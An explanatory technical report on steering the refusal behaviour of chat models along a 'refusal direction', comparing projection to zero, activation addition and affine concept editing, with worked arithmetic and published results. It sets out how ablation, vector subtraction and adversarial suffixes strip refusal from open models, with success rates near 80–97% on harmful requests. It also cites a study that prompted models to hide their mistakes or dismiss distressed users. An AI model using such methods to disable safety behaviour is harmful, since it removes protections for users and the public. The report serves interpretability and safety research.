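# Affine offsets and centering in refusal-direction interventions

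## Refusal directions, and what "linear" and "affine" mean

Chat models are large language models trained to follow instructions but decline harmful ones. A refusal direction is a vector along which the internal state of such a model differs, on average, between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can make the model refuse less or more by editing its state along that vector while it runs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed this for thirteen open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and much later work starts from their procedure.

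Some methods remove the state's entire component along the vector, some add a fixed amount to it, and some set it to the level typical of harmless requests. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argued that this choice matters in practice and that earlier researchers had made it without noticing.

### Activations and the difference in means

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for that token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large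 Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that edit internal states, compares the residual stream to a program's intermediate memory. In this report, an activation is the vector the model holds at one token position and one layer.

Chat models receive each request inside a template, a fixed string of marker tokens that closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's. The markers after the request are a natural place to measure activations, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. Marshall and colleagues take activations at the last marker, while Arditi and colleagues try every marker position after the request and keep the vector that performs best on held-out prompts.

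To find the direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations of each set at a fixed layer and token position. Write μ+ for the harmful mean and μ− for the harmless mean. The refusal direction is the difference:

r = μ+ − μ−

Arditi and colleagues computed r from 128 harmful instructions, sampled from three published collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The direction of r shows how the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them. Refusal is measured below in units of this length.

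The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, but it is less certain what the vector represents. The two sets of prompts differ in what they ask for, but they may also differ in topic and phrasing because they come from different datasets. Wehner and colleagues therefore prefer matched pairs of prompts where researchers can get them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation.

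### Projection onto a vector

Any activation v splits into a part parallel to r and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part is the projection of v onto r:

proj(v) = ((r·v)/‖r‖²) r

Here r·v is the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) and ‖r‖² is the squared length of r. The fraction is a number, the coefficient of v along r, and multiplying r by it gives the parallel part.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmless mean is (3, 4) and the harmful mean is (5, 5), so that r = (2, 1) and ‖r‖² = 5. If a prompt produces the activation v = (6, 8), then r·v = 12 + 8 = 20, the coefficient is 20/5 = 4, and proj(v) = 4r = (8, 4). Subtracting this projection from v leaves (−2, 4), which is perpendicular to r because their dot product is zero.

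The same arithmetic gives a coefficient of 2 for the harmless mean and 3 for the harmful mean. The two means' coefficients differ by 1 in every model because r is defined as the harmful mean minus the harmless mean. The offset, α0 = (r·μ−)/‖r‖², is the position of the harmless mean along r, measured from the origin. It is 2 in this example, but the definition of r does not determine it, and it could also be 0 or −7.

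### Linear and affine functions

In school, any function with a straight-line graph is called linear. In the stricter usage, a linear function also has no constant term, so it always takes zero to zero, while an affine function may have a constant term. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, F = 1.8C + 32, is affine. Doubling the Celsius reading from 10 to 20 raises the Fahrenheit reading from 50 to 68, not to 100. Temperature differences convert without the 32, so a rise of 10 Celsius degrees is a rise of 18 Fahrenheit degrees, whatever the starting temperature.

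Counting refusal along r raises the same issue. On the linear account, the amount of refusal in an activation is its coefficient,

α(v) = (r·v)/‖r‖²

and this is zero at the origin, the activation whose entries are all zero. On the affine account one first picks a reference point v0 and counts from there:

α(v) = (r·v)/‖r‖² − (r·v0)/‖r‖²

If the harmless mean is the reference point, the constant subtracted is the offset α0. The harmless mean then scores 0 and the harmful mean scores 1.

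What it means for an activation to contain "no refusal" depends on whether the zero point is the origin or some typical activation. Marshall and colleagues object that the linear account treats the origin as a "default value" without justification. They point out that typical activations often lie far from the origin, and that the typical level of most behaviors in a network is not "none". In the example above, an activation with coefficient 0 is two units of r below the harmless mean, which is twice the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. Only experiments can show whether a real model works properly in such a state.

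The linear and affine coefficients differ by a constant, so they rank any set of activations in the same order, and ranking prompts by coefficient cannot distinguish the two accounts. Distinguishing them requires setting the coefficient to a chosen value and observing how the model behaves. Even this is uninformative if the model's offset is close to zero, because the origin and the harmless mean then have nearly the same component along r.

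### Three interventions

- Projection to zero, also known as directional ablation, removes the whole component along r: v′ = v − proj(v)
- Activation addition adds a fixed multiple of r, whatever the activation already contains: v′ = v + αr
- Affine concept editing (ACE), the method of Marshall and colleagues, replaces the component with that of the harmless mean plus a chosen multiple of r: v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(μ−) + αr

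Applied to v = (6, 8) in the example, with settings meant to reduce refusal, they end in three different places:

| Intervention | Edited activation | Coefficient along r |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 8) | 4 |
| Projection to zero | (−2, 4) | 0 |
| Activation addition, α = −1 | (4, 7) | 3 |
| ACE, α = 0 | (2, 6) | 2 |

All of these edits leave the perpendicular part, (−2, 4), unchanged. Activation addition moves this activation only to the level of the average harmful prompt, because it started one unit above that average. From a coefficient of 3, the same edit would have reached the harmless level exactly. ACE reaches the harmless level from any starting point. Activation addition doesn't need a zero point, just as converting a rise in temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't require adding 32.

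The map from an activation v to v + αr is affine because it adds a constant term, although Wehner and colleagues list it as "linear addition". Projection to zero is strictly linear. In the dispute about refusal, "affine" refers to the reference point from which the component along r is measured.

The meaning of α also varies from paper to paper. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a study of how to stop models from refusing harmless requests, uses a direction of length one and lets α range from 0 to 1. There, α = 1 means a step of length one, which in the example would cover a little under half the distance between the two means. Projection to zero is unaffected because the length of r cancels out of the formula.

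### Two choices that share the name "centering"

Centering means subtracting an average, and researchers use the word for decisions at two separate points of the procedure.

One decision is which mean to subtract from the harmful mean to get the direction. This is usually the harmless mean, but it could also be the mean over neutral text, or over harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, and each choice can give a different direction. The other decision is the level to which the edit moves the component along that direction. ACE takes this level from the harmless mean. Another option is the midpoint between the harmful and harmless means (a coefficient of 2.5 in the example). Projection to zero doesn't use a mean at this step.

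A researcher can settle either question independently of the other. Arditi and colleagues subtract the harmless mean to obtain r and then project to zero, so they center when finding the direction but leave the level at the origin. Conversely, subtracting the same vector c from every activation leaves r unchanged, since (μ+ − c) − (μ− − c) = μ+ − μ−, but it moves the origin and therefore the target of projection to zero. If c = μ− in the example, the activation (6, 8) becomes (3, 4). Projecting to zero then gives (−1, 2), and adding μ− back gives (2, 6), which is the ACE result with α = 0. ACE with α = 0 is thus projection to zero on centered activations, with the mean added back afterward. The phrase "we centered the activations" is therefore ambiguous unless the author says which average was subtracted and at which step.

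### How researchers score refusal

Evaluating an edit requires deciding whether each of the model's responses is a refusal. The simplest way is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use a list of twelve, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and count a response as a refusal if it contains any of them. Because this method misclassifies some responses, they add a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. A response can contain none of the phrases and still be harmless, for example if it corrects a false premise in the request. Another can open with an apology and then comply. Phrase matching also ignores coherence, so it counts a page of gibberish as a non-refusal, which is a serious problem when testing whether an edit has damaged the model.

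Marshall and colleagues use a second language model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, to identify refusals. After five worked examples, it answers yes or no to whether the AI in an exchange is refusing to answer or cooperate, without judging harm.

Most studies of harmful prompts report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of those prompts that the model complies with according to a stated judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much depends on the judge. They projected the refusal direction to zero in two Llama chat models, collected responses to 520 harmful requests from each, and ran eight evaluators over the identical text. Six of the eight:

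| Evaluator | What counts as a success | ASR, Llama-2-7B | ASR, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | The response, read without the request, gets a flag | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| Phrase matching | None of 37 phrases occurs | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | The response meets written criteria for harm | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | The response is an unambiguous instance of the requested behavior | 88.7% | 90.8% |
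| Llama Guard 3 | The text is unsafe | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o, numerical scale, stated criteria | The average safety score falls below 5 out of 10 | 91.5% | 97.1% |

Phrase matching gives figures near the bottom, even though it accepts any response that is not a refusal. This is probably because its list includes ordinary wording, such as "never" and "is not", that a compliant answer can easily contain. The twelve phrases used by Arditi and colleagues would probably have scored the same responses differently, so two papers that both report phrase matching may not be reporting the same quantity. There is also no human benchmark for these outputs, because Wan and colleagues hand-labeled only the responses to another attack, which appends an optimized string to the prompt.

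Model judges have mostly agreed with human raters where the two have been compared. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters reviewed completions from a refusal-steering study, and Llama Guard 3 matched their consensus on 94.8% of 97 items. In all five errors, it labeled as compliance a response that both raters considered safe. Refusal may also be harder to judge than acceptability. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human and model judges agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of tasks, but in two groups of those tasks they disagreed 8% of the time about whether the model had refused.

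A constant error would do little damage to comparisons. The trouble, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show, is that a judge's errors can vary with the model it is scoring. Let p be the true rate of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The ASR one should expect is

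TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In the example, two systems have the same true ASR of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and mistakes 16% of failures for successes. On the second, it correctly labels 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes. The expected measured ASRs are therefore 0.46 and 0.60, so the second system looks less safe even though the true rates are equal.

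Chouldechova and colleagues extend the point to comparisons between attack methods, and it also applies to edits of activations. Using one judge throughout a study removes differences between judges, but that judge may still be wrong at different rates on fluent answers from one edit and incoherent text from another, which could bias the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose judge counted some responses made up entirely of unknown-word or end-of-text markers as successes until the researchers filtered them out.

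## Projection to zero and addition in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues claimed that chat models need the refusal direction to refuse harmful requests, and that adding it is enough to make them refuse harmless ones. They tested the first claim with projection to zero and the second with activation addition. They used thirteen models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The study is a useful starting point because it applied both operations to the same vector, although under different conditions.

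### Choosing one direction per model

A difference in means exists at every layer and at every marker position after the request, so each model supplies dozens or hundreds of candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that they had not used to compute the means. They measured the log-odds that the response would open with a refusal. If P is the total probability of the tokens with which the model usually begins a refusal, the log-odds are

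log(P / (1 − P))

A value of 0 means even odds, and a negative value means that refusal is the less likely outcome. Each candidate received three scores:

- the average log-odds on harmful prompts under projection to zero
- the average log-odds on harmless prompts after addition of r, which had to exceed 0
- the change that projection to zero caused in the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, which had to stay below 0.1 on a standard measure of the gap between two distributions (KL divergence)

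They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might block refusal merely by stopping the model from writing a word such as "I". They then chose the remaining candidate whose projection to zero made refusal least likely.

The chosen vectors differ widely in strength. Under projection to zero, the average log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt ranged from −4.2 in Qwen 72B, a probability of about 1.4%, to −14.4 in Gemma 2B, a probability of less than one in a million. When r was added, the log-odds of refusing a harmless prompt ranged from 7.7 in Llama 3 8B down to 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, a probability of about 53%. The vector that best removed refusal from Llama 3 70B therefore only just met the requirement for inducing it.

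Projection to zero moves the average harmless prompt by the whole offset. If the offset is large, this tends to disturb the model's behavior on harmless prompts, and the selection procedure rejects vectors that change that behavior too much. The thirteen vectors were therefore selected partly because projection to zero was tolerable for them, so their success does not show that it would be tolerable for other difference-in-means vectors.

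### Every layer against a single layer

Arditi and colleagues set the component along r to zero at every layer and token position, after both attention and the MLP that follows it, so the model could never carry that component from one step to the next. They added r, with a coefficient of 1, at every token position but only at the layer from which r came.

This asymmetry makes the two operations hard to compare. After an addition at one layer, later layers can write more of the component or cancel what the edit added, but projection everywhere prevents both. It also sets the component to zero at layers and positions where r was not measured and where the harmless level may differ. A difference in results could therefore come from the target level or from the number of layers edited.

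Arditi wrote in a forum comment that the team had results showing that projection at every layer was unnecessary because only a narrow range of layers mattered. He said they edited every layer because that procedure was clean and simple.

The team's first account of the work, the April 2024 forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes a different way to induce refusal. Instead of adding r, they set the component along the direction to its average level on harmful prompts:

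v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(μ+)

Because μ+ = μ− + r, the projection of the harmful mean equals r plus the projection of the harmless mean. The formula is therefore the same as affine concept editing with α = 1, some months before Marshall and colleagues named that method. The post used a measured average as the level for "refusal on" but the origin for "refusal off". The later paper replaced the measured average with the addition of r and kept the origin.

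### Bypassing and inducing refusal

To test whether projection bypasses refusal, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. Projection to zero lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe responses across the thirteen models. To test whether addition causes refusal, the researchers used 100 random harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models normally answer. Adding r made the models refuse. With 100 prompts per test, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points.

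A further test compared projection with published jailbreaks on six of the models. It used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, and HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. For this test the researchers built the projection into the model's weights, so no part of the network could write along r. This is mathematically the same as editing the activations, because if the residual stream has no component along r and the network adds none, it still has none.

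The ASR depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request:

| Model | No edit, default system prompt | Projection to zero, default system prompt | Projection to zero, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
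| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's only describes a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues first suspected that this difference explained the gap, so they gave the Llama 2 system prompt to the edited Qwen models. The ASR fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% in Qwen 14B. They then tried twelve system prompts on the two 7B models. The ASR averaged 30.0% in Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% in Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). They tentatively suggest that Llama 2 models respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general.

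The Llama 2 results also limit the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. Projection to zero gives every activation a coefficient of 0 along r, whatever the system prompt. If refusal depended only on that coefficient, changing the system prompt could not restore it. Some of the lost successes may be vague or evasive answers rather than refusals, because the HarmBench classifier counts only unambiguous instances of the requested behavior. Still, the fall in success rate from 62.9% to 4.4% in the 70B model suggests that refusal in these models also depends on something other than the coefficient along r.

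Later research supports this reading. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for eleven groups of refusals, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct, and several components of refusal survived ablation. Steering along any of the directions still produced much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal.

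### The cost to general ability

Arditi and colleagues ran all thirteen edited models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Apart from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the average drop was less than 1%, and most differences were indistinguishable from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 6.3 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

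TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that the benchmark's questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. An edit that removes refusal could plausibly change those answers without damaging the model more generally.

These figures are reassuring about projection to zero in the thirteen models, but the selection procedure had already removed vectors whose projection disturbed harmless prompts. The benchmarks also ran without chat templates, as a public leaderboard did at the time, so they measure ability on plain text rather than in the chat format the directions came from.

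### Erasing a component and shifting it

Suppose two prompts have coefficients a and b along r. Projection to zero sets both coefficients to 0, which erases the difference between them. Addition changes them to a + α and b + α, so their difference is still a − b.

The effect on the two averages follows from the definition of the offset, α0, which is the coefficient of the harmless mean:

| Edit | Average harmless prompt | Average harmful prompt |
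|---|---|---|
| None | α0 | α0 + 1 |
| Projection to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Add r | α0 + 1 | α0 + 2 |
| Subtract r | α0 − 1 | α0 |

Adding r takes the average harmless prompt exactly to the harmful level, and subtracting r takes the average harmful prompt exactly to the harmless level. Neither result depends on α0, so addition does not require deciding where "no refusal" lies. It does require a coefficient, and no single coefficient suits every prompt. For example, the subtraction that brings a harmful prompt to the harmless level pushes a harmless prompt one unit below it.

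Projection to zero needs no coefficient because its target is always the origin. Using it to switch refusal off assumes that the origin is the "off" position. If α0 is 2, as in the earlier example, projection moves the average harmful prompt by three units, though one would be enough, and moves the average harmless prompt by two. Affine concept editing combines projection and addition.

Arditi and colleagues also studied a case in which refusal disappears without any edit to the activations. They appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimized to defeat refusal, to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. As controls, they used random suffixes of the same length and a set of harmless instructions. They then measured the cosine similarity between r and the last token's activation, which is how closely the two vectors align. The similarity was high for harmful instructions, with or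 without random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions.

This result fits the idea that the harmless level is the natural "off" position, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one suffix and one small model. The result fits the linear account equally well if that model's harmless level is close to zero.

### Where activation addition came from

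Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Activation Addition*, before anyone applied it to refusal at this scale. They worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model without chat training. To obtain a steering vector, they ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the activations. They then multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient" and added it to the activations of a new prompt. In one test, they generated 200 completions per layer with a wedding vector. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the vector.

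They chose the coefficient and the layer by search, and the coefficient's absolute value was typically between 3 and 15. They also found that adding the activation for the desired prompt alone worked less well than adding the difference between that activation and the one for a second prompt. Subtracting a contrasting activation thus helped isolate the direction, although the method did not use an average as a target level.

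*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) replaced the single pair with a dataset of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the target behavior and one for its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between activations at the answer letter, and the method adds it at every position after the user's prompt. Wehner and colleagues prefer matched pairs of this kind, unlike the separate collections of prompts that Arditi and colleagues used.

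Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors, including refusal, and combined steering with system prompts. For refusal in Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer on 50 held-out questions was:

| System prompt | Subtract the vector | No vector | Add the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Encourages refusal | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Discourages refusal | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

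The effect of the same step depended on the starting point. Subtraction lowered the probability by 0.33 under the prompt that discouraged refusal, but by only 0.13 under the prompt that encouraged it. Addition raised the probability in two cases and lowered it by 0.03 in the third, which may be noise because the test used 50 questions. Gains near the top are small because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The table still illustrates Marshall and colleagues' objection that contrastive activation addition does not account for how much of the behavior is already present, so the coefficient alone does not determine how the steered model behaves.

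Panickssery and colleagues found that larger coefficients also degraded open-ended text, according to both human readers and GPT-4, so they restricted the range. They report that steering changed GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers in the intended direction for all seven behaviors. Arditi and colleagues interpret the refusal results less favorably, saying that steering was effective on multiple-choice questions but not in long answers.

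### Can subtraction do the work of projection?

Arditi reported in the forum discussion that the team had also tried to remove refusal by subtracting r at particular layers, but could not do so consistently while keeping the model coherent. He described this evidence as anecdotal. In the published paper, Arditi and colleagues compared projection with addition-based methods by cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and concluded that projection was "more surgical". One reason may be that subtraction moves harmless activations away from their usual level even when there is no refusal to remove, as the table of averages above suggests.

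Arditi also offered a rough explanation, which he said might be wrong. Some features seem continuous, such as sentiment, which runs from very bad to extremely good and can be steered in both directions. Others seem binary, and he placed refusal among them. Adding the vector switches a binary feature on, but to switch it off, erasing the component makes more sense than pushing it below zero.

The distinction is plausible, but it assumes that a component of zero means "off". On the affine account, subtracting r from an average harmful prompt lowers refusal to the ordinary level of a harmless prompt, rather than making it negative. Even for a binary feature, then, whether an edit switches it off or pushes it past "off" depends on the reference point.

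Subtraction has worked better in more recent experiments. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, added and subtracted difference-in-means vectors at one layer of three newer models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. On the 100 JailbreakBench instructions, subtraction raised the attack success rate from 0% to 80% in Gemma, from 2% to 85% in Llama and from 4% to 83% in Qwen. Addition reduced each model's answer rate on harmless Alpaca prompts from at least 99% to at most 3%.

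The judge for the harmful prompts was Llama Guard 2, which would label gibberish as safe, so most of the successes must contain recognizable unsafe content. These successes go against the early anecdotal failures. But Cheng and colleagues chose their vectors partly by how well subtraction bypassed refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose theirs by projection. The ASR figures for subtraction also cover only harmful prompts, while going by the table of averages, subtraction should do the most damage on harmless ones.

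### How an added vector takes effect

Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which parts of a model carry the effect of an added vector. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes scores that determine which earlier positions to read from and values that determine what information to bring forward. An added vector could change either.

To measure how much of steering's effect depends on changes in attention scores, the researchers ran the model twice for each generated token. In the first run, they stored the attention scores without a steering vector. In the second, they added the vector but forced the model to use the stored scores. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average across the three models, and by at most 15%. Holding the values fixed instead reduced it by 64% on average. Removing only the vector's direct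 contribution to the values reduced it by 47%, and removing its direct contribution to the small networks reduced it by 45%.

The algebra explains part of this result. A head's output is a weighted average over positions, and the weights add up to one. If every position contains the same added vector, the average contains it too, whatever the weights are. There is one complication: the model rescales each activation according to its overall size before attention reads it. The added vector s therefore contributes a positive multiple of a fixed vector to the output of head h:

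svv_h(s) = (s ⊙ γ) W_h

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, γ holds the learned scale for each entry, and W_h is the matrix that turns a normalized activation into the head's output. Cheng and colleagues call this fixed vector, which is the same for every prompt, a steering value vector. Only its multiple varies with the input. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount at the point where the researcher applies it, but the later rescaling reduces its effect more when the activation is already large.

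When the researchers translated these vectors into the model's vocabulary, many matched words about prohibition or harm, even in some cases where the original steering vector matched nothing intelligible. That is consistent with the earlier doubt about whether r represents refusal, harmfulness or a mixture.

Adversarial suffixes appear to work differently from an added vector, which mostly changes the information that attention heads copy from the tokens they attend to. In the Qwen 1.8B experiment, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. The suffix shifted these heads' attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix itself, and their output along r fell.

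Cheng and colleagues also found that 8% to 11% of the connections among a model's components were enough to recover 85% of the effect of steering. In Gemma and Llama, they trained two further steering vectors by optimization and compared the connections through which each vector acted. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A vector can therefore control refusal without lying close to the difference in means, so effective steering along r does not establish that r is the model's own axis of refusal. These experiments only added vectors, at a single layer per model, so they do not show whether projection to zero acts through the same connections.

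## Affine concept editing on Llama 3 8B and nine other models

Activation addition preserves the difference between two prompts' activations along the refusal direction. Projection to zero removes that difference, but only by setting the component along the direction to zero. Marshall and colleagues wanted an edit that removes the difference and lets the researcher choose the component's value. They derived one by measuring activations from a reference point, and they showed that each earlier method uses only some of the terms in this edit.

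### Two decompositions of an activation

Write perp(v) for the part of v perpendicular to r, so that perp(v) = v − proj(v). The linear decomposition of an activation is then

v = perp(v) + a r, where a = (r·v)/‖r‖²

Activation addition shifts a by a fixed amount, and projection to zero sets it to 0. A researcher could also set a to any other value.

The affine decomposition starts from a reference point v0 and splits only the displacement from it:

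v = v0 + perp(v − v0) + b r, where b = (r·(v − v0))/‖r‖²

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the refusal direction is r = (2, 1), the harmless mean is (3, 4) and the activation is (6, 8). The linear decomposition of the activation is (−2, 4) + 4r. The affine decomposition, which uses the harmless mean as the reference point, is (3, 4) + (−1, 2) + 2r. The refusal coefficient is 4 in the linear decomposition and 2 in the affine one.

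Setting b to a chosen value α gives the general edit:

v′ = v0 + perp(v − v0) + αr = v − proj(v) + proj(v0) + αr

The second form follows because the perpendicular part of v0 cancels. The edit therefore depends on the reference point only through its component along r, which Marshall and colleagues write as α0r, where α0 is a single number. Two very different reference points give the same edit if they have the same component along r.

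The earlier methods leave out some of these terms:

| Method | Removes proj(v) | Adds α0r | Adds a multiple of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | No | No | Yes |
| Projection to zero | Yes | No | No |
| Projection, then addition of r | Yes | No | Yes |
| ACE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marshall and colleagues attribute the third method to Arditi and colleagues, but the match is inexact. The edit in the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* already included the offset, and the edit in the later paper added r without removing anything first.

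### Deriving the edit from two conditions

The general edit does not specify the offset or the length of the vector that α multiplies. Marshall and colleagues set both by requiring the average edited activation to match the harmless mean at α = 0 and the harmful mean at α = 1.

Let w be a vector parallel to μ+ − μ−, with unknown length, and let β be the unknown offset in units of w. The edit is

v′ = v − proj(v) + βw + αw

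Here proj(v) is the projection onto w, which doesn't depend on the length of w. Since v − proj(v) has no component along w, the two conditions become

- at α = 0: βw = proj(μ−)
- at α = 1: βw + w = proj(μ+)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

w = proj(μ+) − proj(μ−) = proj(μ+ − μ−) = μ+ − μ−

The last step holds because μ+ − μ− is already parallel to w, so projecting it changes nothing. The vector w is therefore r itself, at its full length. The first condition then gives β = (r·μ−)/‖r‖², which is the offset α0. Substituting both results yields ACE:

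v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(μ−) + αr

The conditions refer to averages, but ACE gives every activation the same component along r, so that component matches for each prompt. The full averages also match for any mixture of the two original prompt sets, because the harmful and harmless means differ only by r and the edit doesn't change the perpendicular part they share. For other kinds of prompt, or at token positions where the means weren't measured, the derivation guarantees only the component along r.

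### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose that activations are single numbers, with the harmless mean at 6 and the harmful mean at 10. Then r = 4 and the offset is 6/4 = 1.5. Take one harmless prompt at 5 and one harmful prompt at 11:

| Edit | Harmless prompt | Harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 11 |
| Projection to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract r | 1 | 7 |
| Add r | 9 | 15 |
| ACE, α = 0 | 6 | 6 |
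| ACE, α = 1 | 10 | 10 |

After subtraction, the harmful prompt is still slightly above the harmless mean, while the harmless prompt is 5 below it. Projection to zero puts both prompts 6 below the harmless mean, or 1.5 times the distance between the two means.

Projecting and then adding r would put both prompts at 4. That is below the ordinary harmless level, even though adding r is meant to induce refusal. Reaching the harmful mean would require adding 2.5r.

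The 2.5 is ACE's setting of 1 plus the offset of 1.5. In general, ACE with setting α is the same edit as projecting and then adding (α + α0)r, so a researcher who projects and then searches over coefficients can produce every edit that ACE can. ACE adds a scale on which 0 and 1 have known meanings before the search begins. The offset matters more for plain projection, which allows only one level.

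ACE also moves harmless prompts when α = 0. In the example, it raises the harmless prompt from 5 to 6 because it replaces each prompt's level with the average.

### Standardized steering

Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardized if a given setting makes the model show the behavior equally strongly on every prompt. They also require that a setting of 1 produce the behavior and a setting of 0 produce its absence. They assign 1 to refusal but note that the opposite choice would work equally well.

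Activation addition cannot meet this definition in a model that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, because at α = 0 it leaves that behavior unchanged. Projection to zero comes closer because it treats all prompts alike, but it offers no control over the degree of refusal. ACE sets the component along the refusal direction to the same chosen value for every prompt at the edited layer, but the model's behavior may still vary between prompts because the perpendicular components differ.

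Setting a component can also be more stable than adding to it, at least in speech models. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, compared the two rules in three text-to-speech systems. They used the same direction and strength for both rules and measured the component relative to the average for speech at normal speed. Without an edit, the word error rate was between 7% and 14%. In the slow condition, addition raised it to between 41% and 86%, while setting the component kept it between 9% and 16%. For moderate changes in speed, the better rule depended on the model.

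Verdini and colleagues attribute this to the way these systems generate speech one step at a time, conditioning each step on what came before. Adding a fixed amount at every step continues to change the speech after it has reached the intended rate, so the effects build up. A rule that sets the component makes no correction once the component is at the target. Chat models also condition on their own output, so the effects of adding a fixed amount could build up in them too. Verdini and colleagues note that changing the reference point only shifts the target values by a constant. Their result therefore supports setting the component rather than adding to it, but doesn't support any particular reference point.

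Marshall and colleagues say that a non-standardized method may be preferable when the goal is to bias a model toward a behavior without fully controlling it. For example, a developer who wants a chat model to be somewhat more cautious still wants it to answer ordinary questions more readily than dangerous ones. Addition preserves the component that helps the model tell these apart, which ACE overwrites.

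An intermediate option is to set the component only for tokens where it is on the wrong side of a threshold. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two such methods against uniform addition. One moved the component to a target level, and the other reflected it across the threshold. The researchers used system prompts to instruct Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B to hide their own mistakes or dismiss distressed users, then steered the models back toward honesty or compassion.

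All three methods restored much of the desired behavior. The two selective methods preserved general ability better than uniform addition did and produced less repetitive text in long conversations. This suggests that it may be better not to edit tokens already at an acceptable level. But the study didn't compare either selective method with ACE, which sets every token.

### Design and results on Llama 3 8B

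Marshall and colleagues took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless prompts from Alpaca. They applied each edit at one middle layer and at every token position. For a range of settings, they generated responses and had Llama 3 70B Instruct judge whether each one was a refusal. They plotted the probability of refusal against α, with separate curves for harmful and harmless prompts. If standardization were perfect, the two curves would coincide.

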